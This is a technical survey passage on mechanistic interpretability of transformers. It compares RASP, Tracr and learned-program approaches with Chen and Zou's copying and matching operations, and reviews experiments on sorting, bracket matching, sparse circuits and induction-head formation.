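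## Other sets of basic operations, and programs written in them

Attention can be divided into operations other than copying, parsing, matching and mapping. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) uses only two, select and aggregate, and presents a small programming language built around them, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language).

### The lookup as a RASP program

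A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` and their positions, `indices`. The `select` step takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equal" or "less than". For each query position, it marks every key position where the comparison holds. The resulting true/false table serves as an attention map. The `aggregate` step uses this table to give each position the average of the values it selected from another sequence. If a position selected only one value, it receives that value unchanged, so the value can be a symbol rather than a number. All other RASP operations work on each position separately, like an MLP.

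Three lines are enough for "A=1 B=2 A=":

```
one_back = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
two_back = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 2, ==), tokens)
answer   = aggregate(select(two_back, one_back, ==), tokens)
```

The first two lines copy, and the third matches:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 | A | = |
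| `one_back` | none | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 | A |
| `two_back` | none | none | A | = | 1 | B | = | 2 |

At position 7, `one_back` is A. Only position 2 has an A in `two_back`, so the program retrieves the token there, which is 1. The same three lines work for a list of any length.

To turn a program into a network, Weiss and colleagues make each `aggregate` an attention head and place it in a layer after all its inputs. The first two lines use only the original tokens and positions, so they become two heads in the first layer. The third becomes a head in the second layer.

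The resulting number of layers is only an upper limit, and it depends on how the program is written. For example, a single copying head could attend one place back from the last position and two places back from every other position. Finding the last position requires the input's length, which RASP computes with a separate `aggregate`, so this version needs three layers.

Parsing is harder to translate because `aggregate` takes averages. In ABAC, A is at positions 0 and 2, whose average is 1, and B is at position 1. If each position collected the average position of its letter, A and B would look the same. The program has to collect a separate yes-or-no sequence for each place instead, which gives (½, 0, ½, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for B. All four sequences use the same selection table, so one head can still collect them all. Mapping becomes one `aggregate` for each place in the input, followed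 by the classifier.

### Averaging and counting

A softmax head and RASP's `aggregate` both average the values they select, so their output doesn't show how many tokens matched. RASP has a separate function, `selector_width`, to recover that count. A ReLU head adds up the values it selects, so three matching tokens produce a larger sum than one match does.

The function relies on a marker at the start of the input. Each position selects the marker and all tokens equal to its own, then averages a value that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If c tokens match, the average is 1/(1 + c), from which an MLP can compute c. In the sequence aabbaabb, each a receives 1/5, which gives a count of 4. Without a marker, the function needs a second head.

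Many of the programs that Weiss and colleagues write rely on counts or averages. One checks whether brackets balance by comparing the share of opening brackets so far with the share of closing ones. Another labels each token with the number of different tokens that occur as often as that token, which requires counting twice.

Chen and Zou's list has no such operation, and this is its largest gap. Their model can count how often each letter appears, because a copying table filled with ones adds up all the token vectors. The linear classifier can then pick the most frequent letter. But it cannot decide whether two counts are equal, because a linear score cannot be highest when their difference is zero and lower on either side. An MLP can make this comparison in the same layer, whereas the simplified model would need another attention layer.

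### Copying by condition, and matching pairs and triples

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses two attention operations. Conditional COPY retrieves the content of the one earlier position that meets a condition. Conditional MEAN averages the values at all earlier positions that meet a condition. The condition can be about position or content, so COPY covers both copying and matching.

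MLPs supply the other operations: multiplication, choosing between two values, and table lookup. With these parts, Feng and colleagues build a transformer with five layers and five heads per layer that evaluates arithmetic expressions by writing out every intermediate step. The numbers are remainders modulo a prime, so there are finitely many of them. Four layers are enough to solve systems of linear equations in the same way. Attention brings the right numbers together and the MLPs calculate with them, so a scheme without MLPs would leave out the calculation.

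Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proposed other basic operations in a 2023 paper, *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*. In sparse averaging, each position lists q other positions and must output the average of their values. One head can do this with vectors whose length grows roughly in proportion to q. In pair matching, each position holds a whole number and must output whether that number and some number in the list add up to a multiple of M.

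One head can match pairs by placing the numbers on a circle, as Strobl and colleagues did with their keys. Each number x is at the angle θ = 2πx/M. With the query (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ) and the key (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ), the score is

cos θᵢ cos θⱼ − sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ + θⱼ)

which reaches 1 exactly when xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M.

Matching triples is much harder for one layer, because an attention score compares only two positions. Suppose M is 100 and the current number is 1. Alice and Bob each have a set of numbers between 10 and 45. Alice adds hers to the list unchanged, and Bob adds 99 − b for each of his numbers b. If both have 30, the list contains 30 and 69, and 1 + 30 + 69 = 100. If they have no number in common, no triple containing the 1 matches. They could therefore use a layer that matched triples to find out whether their sets overlap, which requires them to exchange about as many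 bits as there are possible elements.

As in the INDEX game, Alice can summarize her part of each head's output in a short message, so the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the precision must grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. Adding a second layer does not obviously avoid this requirement, because N numbers form about N²/2 pairs and there are only N positions to store their sums.

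### The Transformer Cookbook's recipes

*The Transformer Cookbook*, by Yang and colleagues, collects attention recipes that include a uniform average, retrieval from the first position, retrieval from the previous position, and index lookup. Retrieval from the first or previous position is copying. Chen and Zou's list lacks both the uniform average and index lookup. Index lookup retrieves the content of a position whose number an earlier layer has computed, as in pointer doubling.

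Their table also gives the kinds of attention each recipe works for. It lists the previous-position recipe only for hard attention. It lists the uniform average for softmax attention and for hard attention that splits its weight between tied positions, but not for hard attention that puts all its weight on one of them. So whether an operation counts as simple depends on the kind of attention as well as the task.

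All these lists describe the same mechanism, and each suits the problems its authors wanted to solve. Chen and Zou's four operations are convenient for describing lookups and templates but awkward for brackets, sorting or arithmetic. A better reason than convenience to prefer one list would be that trained networks use its operations.

### Programs compared with trained networks

In an early test of this kind, Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks, worked out how many layers and heads each program needs, and trained four transformers of that size on each task. The best of the four reached more than 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and 96.0% on the eighth, which was to list the tokens in order of frequency.

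The attention maps matched the programs much less often. They matched fully only for counting tokens with a start marker, and partly for reversing a string. In the reversal network, the second layer attended to the opposite end of the string, as in the program, but the first layer computed the string's length in some other way.

A network can learn to sort without following the RASP program. The program has two layers, but networks with one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy. Their attention was nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues think the networks counted how often each symbol appeared and worked out the order from the counts. This is possible because the alphabet is small.

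In another experiment, the training also penalized attention maps that differed from the program's. On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, the networks then reached over 99% accuracy with maps close to the program's. The networks could therefore learn the program's solution, but ordinary training had led them to a different one.

### Compiling programs into weights

Weiss and colleagues work out only how many layers and heads a program needs. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, also produces the weights. It gives each variable of the program its own part of the residual stream, so one can see what every head does.

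*ALTA* (2024) describes another language and a compiler for it. An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and an MLP function. The compiled networks reuse the same weights in every layer, and the number of layers they run can depend on the input, whereas RASP has no loops of this kind. ALTA has only limited support for numerical computation.

Researchers know the true decomposition of a compiled network in advance, so they can use such networks to test methods for analysing neural networks. A method fails the test if it cannot recover the known program. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), one collection for this purpose contains 121 RASP programs, all written by GPT-4, and another contains 86 programs with their compiled transformers.

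Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because compiled networks differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that Tracr's networks use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need. A method that works when each variable has its own place in the vector, as in a compiled network, may fail when training has mixed the variables together.

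### Training networks that convert into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train a restricted transformer and then convert it into Python code that computes exactly the same function. Every vector consists of separate named variables. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and a learned table maps each value of the query variable to the value of the key variable that it matches. If several positions match, the head attends to the closest. Training starts with a soft mixture of options for each of these choices and gradually sharpens it until one option remains.

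Their first example is close to Chen and Zou's lookup. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in "a1b2b2a", and the answer is the number that followed the same letter earlier. A two-layer network with one head per layer answered every test example correctly. In the extracted code, the two heads form an induction head. Chen and Zou say this program inspired their own copying and matching layers.

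The code also shows that the network copies using a table that maps position 2 to position 1, position 3 to position 2 and so on, rather than a general rule for "one place back". The table maps position 9, the last possible position, to position 0. This does no harm because no later token reads what position 9 stores, but the program could not handle longer inputs.

Friedman and colleagues added a separate kind of head for counting. With it, they found programs with over 99% accuracy on five of the seven RASP tasks they tried. Their best programs for the other two tasks reached 98.4% on the double count and 75.7% on ranking tokens by frequency. The programs were often inelegant. One sorting program was about 300 lines long, and one of its heads attended to a 1 when filling early places and a 4 when filling later ones. On the longest inputs and largest vocabularies, accuracy fell more than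 50 percentage points below that of standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because they could write a perfect program by hand for many of these tasks.

#### A stricter test

These percentages count individual output tokens. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 such networks on nine tasks and also counted how often the complete answer was right:

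| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each token | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Double count | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These are the best networks for each task. The counting program had a perfect score but still contained an error. Given seven copies of the digit 4, it counted seven correctly but output 6, because no training example had the answer 7 and the classifier therefore had no label for it. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs.

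Having the code made this error easy to explain, but the program for ranking by frequency was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in second place and found that a head had correctly counted four 4s. The classifier then used this count to lower the score of 3 by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, which put 4 ahead. They could explain this answer but not the whole method of the program, which had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

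Converting a network into code before training has fully sharpened its choices can also change its behavior. One addition network got 90.5% of complete answers right while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2% right.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) restrict the network further, so that attention only moves numbers and small MLPs do all the arithmetic. They found two recognizable kinds of head. One copies by attending a fixed distance back, and the other picks the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. Chen and Zou's list does not include this comparison by size, because its matching operation only finds equal tokens.

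### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

The networks in the previous section all had architectures designed for conversion into code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead start from small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the standard way. They first rewrite the whole network as a program in their own dialect of RASP, which uses softmax averages. Each first-layer head gives four `select` steps, one for each part of the attention score. Each later layer multiplies the number of lines in the program.

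The second stage removes every line that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules such as "equal" or "one place back". Huang and colleagues count the extraction as a success if the short program gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For one network with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent symbol, the first stage produced 16,201,616 lines and the second reduced them to three. The short program averages all the tokens and picks the largest entry.

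Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, the best network still worked on the longer inputs, and the method extracted a program for each. The method failed on the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. For 14 of 17 formal languages, a network worked on the longer inputs, and the method succeeded for nine of these.

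The method automatically extracted a program for copying strings without repeated symbols from the weights of an ordinary network. This program is an induction head, with one copying step and one matching step. The 11 tasks include no template matching, so they don't test parsing in a comparable way. Several of the other programs work by counting. For example, the program for brackets nested up to four deep averages all tokens so far and allows the string to end only if opening and closing brackets are equally frequent.

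The figure of eight out of eight refers to the best network for each task. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks per task that differed only in their random starting point:

| Task | Worked on longer inputs | Program extracted | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of two symbols | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 | 3 |
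| Copying backwards, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method succeeded for 56 of these 80 networks, or 70%. The networks that worked on longer inputs were usually the ones with short programs, but there were exceptions. Different starting points could also lead to different programs for the same task, so one extracted program does not show how every network of that kind solves it.

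Some failures come from the method's assumption that a linear function can replace layer normalization. This was false for the five formal languages where a network worked on longer inputs but the method found no program. Other networks may have no short program to find. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and looked for programs that matched them only at the lengths they could handle. This worked for three networks. The other three gave the right answers in some way that the method could not simplify.

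Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, since its training text is so varied. Parts of a model might still reduce to one.

### Are programs too hard to parse?

Chen and Zou justify their own approach partly by criticizing this line of work. They say the explanations from RASP and Tracr are "still hard to parse" and of little help in finding quantitative limits, such as the minimum number of layers a task needs.

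The first complaint is fair only for some programs. Nobody has fully explained the 2,000-line ranking programs, but the three-line program for "A=1 B=2 A=" is easier to follow than a set of weight matrices. Huang and colleagues extracted programs just as short from ordinary networks. A program's length seems to depend more on the task and how the network solved it than on the language.

The second complaint was largely correct for the original RASP. Like any construction, a program gives only an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a transformer needs, and Weiss and colleagues note that it does not specify the vector length.

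Later work has changed this with a stricter dialect, C-RASP, in which a program can only count earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues restate a theorem that a C-RASP program of depth k can define a language if and only if a fixed-precision transformer with k layers can recognize it. So showing that no depth-two program defines a language also shows that two layers are too few to recognize it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also give an upper limit on width, about twice the number of variables in the program.

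*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs, and another for constructing them from examples. Verifying transformers in general is undecidable.

These results do not cover all of Chen and Zou's scheme. Huang and colleagues show that C-RASP corresponds to programs in their dialect that never read positions, with some restrictions on the weights. Copying from the previous position requires reading positions, so even the short induction-head program needs an extension of the language.

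## Small transformers trained on the tasks

To compare their theorems with what networks learn, Chen and Zou trained attention-only transformers of different depths on the four tasks by stochastic gradient descent:

| Task | Symbols | Input length | At chance | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classification | 500 | 7 | None | 1 layer |
| In-context question answering | 100 questions, 100 answers | 3k + 2 for k pairs | 1 layer | 2 layers |
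| Template matching | 210 | Template length + 1 | 1 layer | 2 layers |
| In-context template matching | 100 for the questions, 100 answers | 7k + 6 for k pairs | 1 and 2 layers | 3 layers, and 4 layers faster |

Two-layer networks learned template matching quickly and question answering more slowly. Extra heads made memorization easier but otherwise made little difference. On in-context template matching with four stored questions, three-layer networks learned faster with one head in the last layer than with several. The construction behind Theorem 5.6 needs ten heads in that layer for templates of length five, so the trained network must do something different there.

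These results agree with the theorems at every depth, but the networks had help.

### A head start for the first layer

For every task except sequence classification, Chen and Zou set the first attention layer's initial query and key weights to the pattern from their own constructions instead of random values. For question answering, the pattern was the copying table; for template matching, the identity that makes equal tokens attend to each other; and for in-context template matching, that identity with a mask between questions. They say they wanted to give the networks a favourable starting point because randomly initialized ones could fail at the harder tasks even with enough layers.

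The successes therefore show that training can complete a solution whose first step is already in place, not that it can find copying or parsing without help. In template matching, the identity matrix even supplies the diagonal entries for symbols that never occur in training, which gradient descent could not learn.

The starting weights may also explain some of the failures. Theorem 5.2 rules out a perfect score for one layer, but with two pairs it allows up to 75%, well above chance. In the copying table, the last position attends to the question just before it and gives every other position a score of zero. A ReLU normally passes no gradient when its input is zero or less, so gradient descent cannot raise the scores of the answers. In the parsing pattern, the closing token matches only itself, so the last position receives nothing from the letters. If the networks used ReLU attention and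 started from these patterns with no added noise, a single layer could only guess, even if better weights would let it do more. One-layer networks with random starting weights would have been a better control.

For a similar reason, the failure of two-layer models on in-context templates is only weak evidence that every solution needs three layers. The mask keeps scores between different questions below zero, where training has no signal to raise them. If a two-layer solution exists that compares letters across questions in its first layer, it would be very hard for training to find. The experiment does give some reason to think that a masked parsing layer needs two more layers after it.

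Chen and Zou also present attention maps for a few inputs. In the first layer, the two As in "AAB=" attend to each other, as do the two Bs in "ABB=". The layer had this pattern before training, so the maps mainly show that training preserved it. A matching head would also produce the same maps.

For question answering, Chen and Zou identify copying in the first layer and matching in the second. The matching is more informative because only the first layer started with an advantage. Their description is hard to check because they place the copied 1 at the fourth position in one sentence and at the third in the next. They also label both maps with the same input, although the second map appears to belong to a question about B. In "A=1 B=2 A=", the fourth token is B, which belongs to the other pair. If the network copied the 1 there, it was not following the construction. Chen and Zou did not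 remove or alter any head to test whether the answers depended on it.

### Unseen symbols with one attention layer

Boix-Adserà and colleagues set a harder test, in which the training and test sets have no symbols in common. They prove that a transformer with one softmax attention layer, followed by an MLP, can pass it for any finite set of templates that don't overlap. The theorem covers very wide networks in which the attention and MLP weights keep their random starting values and only the final linear layer learns. With n training examples, the error on an unseen sequence is at most about

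C·√(1/n) + C·√(1/ρ)

where C is a constant that depends on the task and ρ measures the variety of the symbols. If no symbol appears in more than 1% of the examples of any template, ρ is at least 100. More examples are not enough by themselves, because the second term shrinks only if the examples also use more symbols.

The proof compares inputs by how similarly the random network responds to them. Suppose the templates are αα and αβ, and the test input is CC. With enough variety in the training symbols, CC shares no symbol with most training examples. By symmetry, it then has one similarity to nearly all the αα examples, such as AA and BB, and another to nearly all the αβ examples. The training example AA has almost the same similarities, so the final layer gives CC almost the same label as AA. This works only if CC's similarities to the training examples differ from those of an αβ input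 such as CD.

In an ordinary fully connected network without attention, the two profiles are the same, because similarity depends on how many positions hold the same symbol, and neither CC nor CD matches a training example in any position. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that these networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they are trained on. Attention compares the tokens within an input to each other, and whether two tokens are equal does not depend on which alphabet is used.

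#### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

Chen and Zou prove that one layer cannot do template matching, while Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that one layer can learn it. Both are right, because Chen and Zou's network has no MLP. A single head with fixed weights is enough to see the difference. Let the last position draw on three letters with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let an MLP add up the squares of the resulting token entries:

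| Template | Example | Collected vector | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ααα | AAA | 1.0 A | 1.00 |
| ααβ | AAB | 0.8 A + 0.2 B | 0.68 |
| αβα | ABA | 0.7 A + 0.3 B | 0.58 |
| αββ | ABB | 0.5 A + 0.5 B | 0.50 |
| αβγ | ABC | 0.5 A + 0.3 B + 0.2 C | 0.38 |

The sum depends only on the template, so it identifies all five templates. The collected vectors still have the linear dependence that prevents a linear classifier from telling the templates apart, but squaring removes it. The head copies by position and never compares two tokens, so this network solves template matching without a parsing head. The claim that templates need two layers is therefore limited to attention-only networks, and a full transformer that passes the test may not contain the parsing step.

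#### Adding the identity

Transformers needed surprisingly many examples to learn even very simple template tasks. Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose adding one trainable number a to each head, which changes the score from hᵢᵀMhⱼ to

hᵢᵀMhⱼ + a(hᵢ · hⱼ)

The new term increases the score for pairs of equal tokens. Every such pair in the training data adjusts the same number a, which also applies to symbols not seen in training. On several template tasks, this cut the data needed by about a factor of ten. Chen and Zou's starting weights also contain the identity matrix, but they set its scale in advance, while here the model learns it during training.

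Outputting an unseen symbol is a separate problem. In the simplest version, the network has to repeat a single input symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that with long embeddings, the error on an unseen symbol barely falls at the start of training. Giving each head a second number, b, and adding b times the identity matrix to the product of its value and output matrices corrects this. The proof covers only the start of training, but their experiments show the same failure and the same improvement.

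They also added both numbers to every head of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, for a total of 288 extra parameters. In models trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, this lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two datasets and from 64.00 to 60.46 on the smaller one. These modest gains suggest that comparing and copying tokens regardless of their identity is also useful outside artificial tasks.

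### One task, several solutions

Training can find more than one solution to even a very small task. In indirect object identification, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reduces the task to three names between two markers. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is John, and after "John Mary John" it is Mary. With six names there are only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so the experiment did not test the model on new inputs.

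A one-layer network with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A two-head version with the same number of parameters solved the task perfectly. One of its heads mainly added both names, and the other mainly added the right name and subtracted the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancelled out.

A simple version of this idea adds the first two names and subtracts the third. For "John Mary Mary", John scores 1, Mary scores 1 − 1 = 0, and every absent name scores 0. A single head cannot do this, because it writes the same content for a name at every position. When the names are always in the same positions, copying with a plus or minus sign is enough, and the network doesn't need matching to find which name occurs twice.

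A network with two layers of one head each also solved the task, but differently. Its first layer moved information about the earlier names to the position of the third name, and its second layer used that information. To test this, the study subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for the queries, 93 for the values and 27 for the keys. These drops would not have occurred if the two heads worked independently.

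#### Two ways to sort

The two networks in that comparison had different architectures, but Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found different solutions in networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had to write out a list of whole numbers, usually 16 different ones, in increasing order. The networks had two layers, one attention head per layer, MLPs and no positional encoding.

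Gatmiry and colleagues compared networks that all sorted lists of the training length perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks, which they call single-stage, still sorted every list, while others, which they call two-stage, got almost none right. Removing the first attention layer ruined sorting in both kinds. Only the two-stage networks could sort lists much longer than those in training.

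Numbers in longer lists are closer together. For 16 numbers between 1 and 256, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is about 15, but for 256 numbers every gap is 1. Single-stage networks fail on runs of consecutive numbers even when the list is the same length as in training. Random test lists almost never contain long runs, so these networks appear perfect on them.

In two-stage networks, the first layer handled small gaps and the second took over as gaps grew. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a token they chose. Redirecting the second layer changed the output to that token nearly every time, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer, along the path that bypasses the second, had less effect as the gap grew. The first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search by giving it an upper limit for the next number.

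Small changes in the scale of the starting weights determined which solution emerged. With 100 networks per setting, the results were:

| Scale in layer 1 | Scale in layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

This is a reason to be cautious about Chen and Zou's experiments, which changed the starting weights much more. If a slightly larger scale in one layer can determine how a network sorts, a ready-made attention pattern may well determine how it answers questions.

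Four-layer networks learned four kinds of solution, which needed one, two, three or all four attention layers. When all layers started with weights of the same scale, none of the 50 networks learned a one-layer solution, but 14 did when the later layers started with smaller weights. Only these one-layer solutions failed on longer lists. Adding a second head per layer also removed the failure, even in single-layer networks, so handling longer lists does not strictly require a second stage.

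More layers aren't always better. When the task was only to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks handled longer lists better than two-stage ones. Two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which becomes more common as lists grow.

### What attention maps can hide

Gatmiry and colleagues could tell the two kinds of network apart by removing a layer. Attention maps alone are less reliable. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with nested brackets. After "([]", the only closing bracket that fits is ")", because the square brackets are already paired. One would expect an attention head to look for the most recent bracket still open, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

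Wen and colleagues prove that the second layer of a two-layer network can instead attend equally to every position. The first layer marks each bracket with its type and depth. In the second, matching brackets contribute opposite amounts and cancel, so only the unclosed brackets remain in the average. An MLP can then work out which one must close next. They also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached over 99% accuracy. The attention map of such a network is the same for every input of a given length, so it contains no information about the brackets.

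Ordinary training also led to very different maps. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, and all of them reached at least 97% accuracy. They compared the maps that 40 networks with different random starting weights produced for the same input, summing the squared differences between entries. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer's output in advance. Consistent maps may therefore reflect how little freedom the networks had, and this concern also applies to Chen and Zou's maps.

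Interpreting a single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can produce two networks that compute different functions but share any chosen matrix. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that trained networks are equally ambiguous. They note that their objection to interpreting one component in isolation doesn't apply to studies that trace how the parts of a network work together.

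#### Removing and replacing parts

Ablation means removing a component and measuring what the model can no longer do. Researchers may set the component's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often better because later layers may never have received a zero there and could fail for that reason alone. A drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the component, but not what the component did.

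Activation patching is a more specific test, in which researchers replace one of the model's internal vectors with the vector from another input and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. For example, suppose a network answers "A=1 B=2 A=" by copying and then matching. If we replace the first layer's output at the final equals sign with the one from "A=1 B=2 B=", the second layer should look up B and the answer should change from 1 to 2. A network that used the final "A=" in some other way might not respond like this.

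A position may still contribute to the answer even if patching it doesn't change the output. In Chen and Zou's own construction for this input, positions 0, 1 and 2 all hold the answer 1 after the first layer. Patching position 2 alone with its vector from "A=2 B=1 A=" leaves two votes for 1 against one for 2, so the output stays the same. Patching all three positions together would change the output to 2.

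### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used both kinds of test on transformers trained to predict Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries of each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many parts.

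They then wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that still performed well when they fixed every other part of the model at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The team also worked out three of the circuits by hand and checked their descriptions with patching experiments.

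One of the three circuits closely resembles copying and matching. The input contains either `current = set()` or `current = ""`, and the model later has to predict `.add` if `current` is a set or `+=` if it is a string. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the token that holds its value. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches the two occurrences and retrieves the value. The variable corresponds to A in "A=1 B=2 A=", and the set or string corresponds to 1. Nobody had put a copying pattern into the layer 4 head, so this circuit is better evidence than Chen and Zou's maps that training can find the two steps unaided. However, Gao and colleagues are more cautious about this circuit than about the other two, and say only that they believe the model works this way.

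The circuit for closing a string needs nine connections. An early MLP detects quotation marks and records whether they are single or double. A head in layer 10 attends to the opening quotation mark and retrieves its type. The head retrieves by content, but this is not quite matching, because it attends to any quotation mark rather than to a token equal to the current one.

A third circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It counts by averaging, which is not one of Chen and Zou's four operations. One head attends almost equally to every position and averages a signal that marks opening brackets, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models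 of similar ability. This tests the explanation more strongly than repeating the original task would, because the explanation could easily have failed on inputs that weren't used to find it.

Sparse models are much easier to study, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and their circuits are not always clean. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing parts with averages is an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

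*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an understandable role of their own, far more than in ordinary models. However, the sparsity constraint may also change which solution a model learns, so finding a circuit in a sparse model does not show that an ordinary model uses the same one.

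Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an existing ordinary one by training the sparse model together with translations between the two models' internal vectors. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, whose probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They describe these results as preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

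## How the operations are learned during training

Studying a finished network can reveal which operations it uses, but not whether it learned them separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts the best-known observation from training, that induction heads emerge abruptly just as models become much better at using information from their input. If a network learned copying and matching separately, one might expect it to improve in two steps instead. An induction head needs both operations, so either the network learns them together or whichever it learns first is of little use until it learns the other.

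### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a lookup task like "A=1 B=2 A=". Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The labels changed from input to input. For a long time the network only guessed between the two labels, which gave 50% accuracy. Then the loss, the error that training minimizes, dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

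To find the cause, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the network's activations at ideal values from the start and let it learn the rest. They call this clamping. They divide the circuit into three parts:

- A first-layer head copies each character to the position of its label.
- A second-layer head compares the final character with the copied ones.
- The same second-layer head writes the label it has found to the output.

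Chen and Zou would call the first part copying. The other two are the halves of matching, which determine where the head looks and what it writes. With a single active head in the second layer, the results were:

| Held fixed | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copying, comparing, writing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Copying | Comparing, writing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
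| Writing | Copying, comparing | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Copying and writing | Comparing | Nearly smoothly |
| Copying and comparing | Writing | Smoothly |

The plateau appeared only when the network had to learn at least two parts at once. Simple multiplication can produce the same effect. Suppose that training has to make the product abc equal to 1 and that the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a in proportion to

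(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Progress is therefore very slow at first and then rapid when all three have to grow together. Singh and colleagues use a version of this example with vectors to explain their results.

They also found that more kinds of character made comparing harder to learn but not writing, while more labels made writing harder but not comparing. Either change delayed the drop in loss. This is good evidence that comparing and writing are learned separately, even though the network benefits from them only in combination. Chen and Zou's list, however, treats them as one operation.

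The second layer normally had eight heads, and several became induction heads. A network with only one of them active throughout training still learned the task, but later. Removing any single head after training lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if the finished network hardly needs them.

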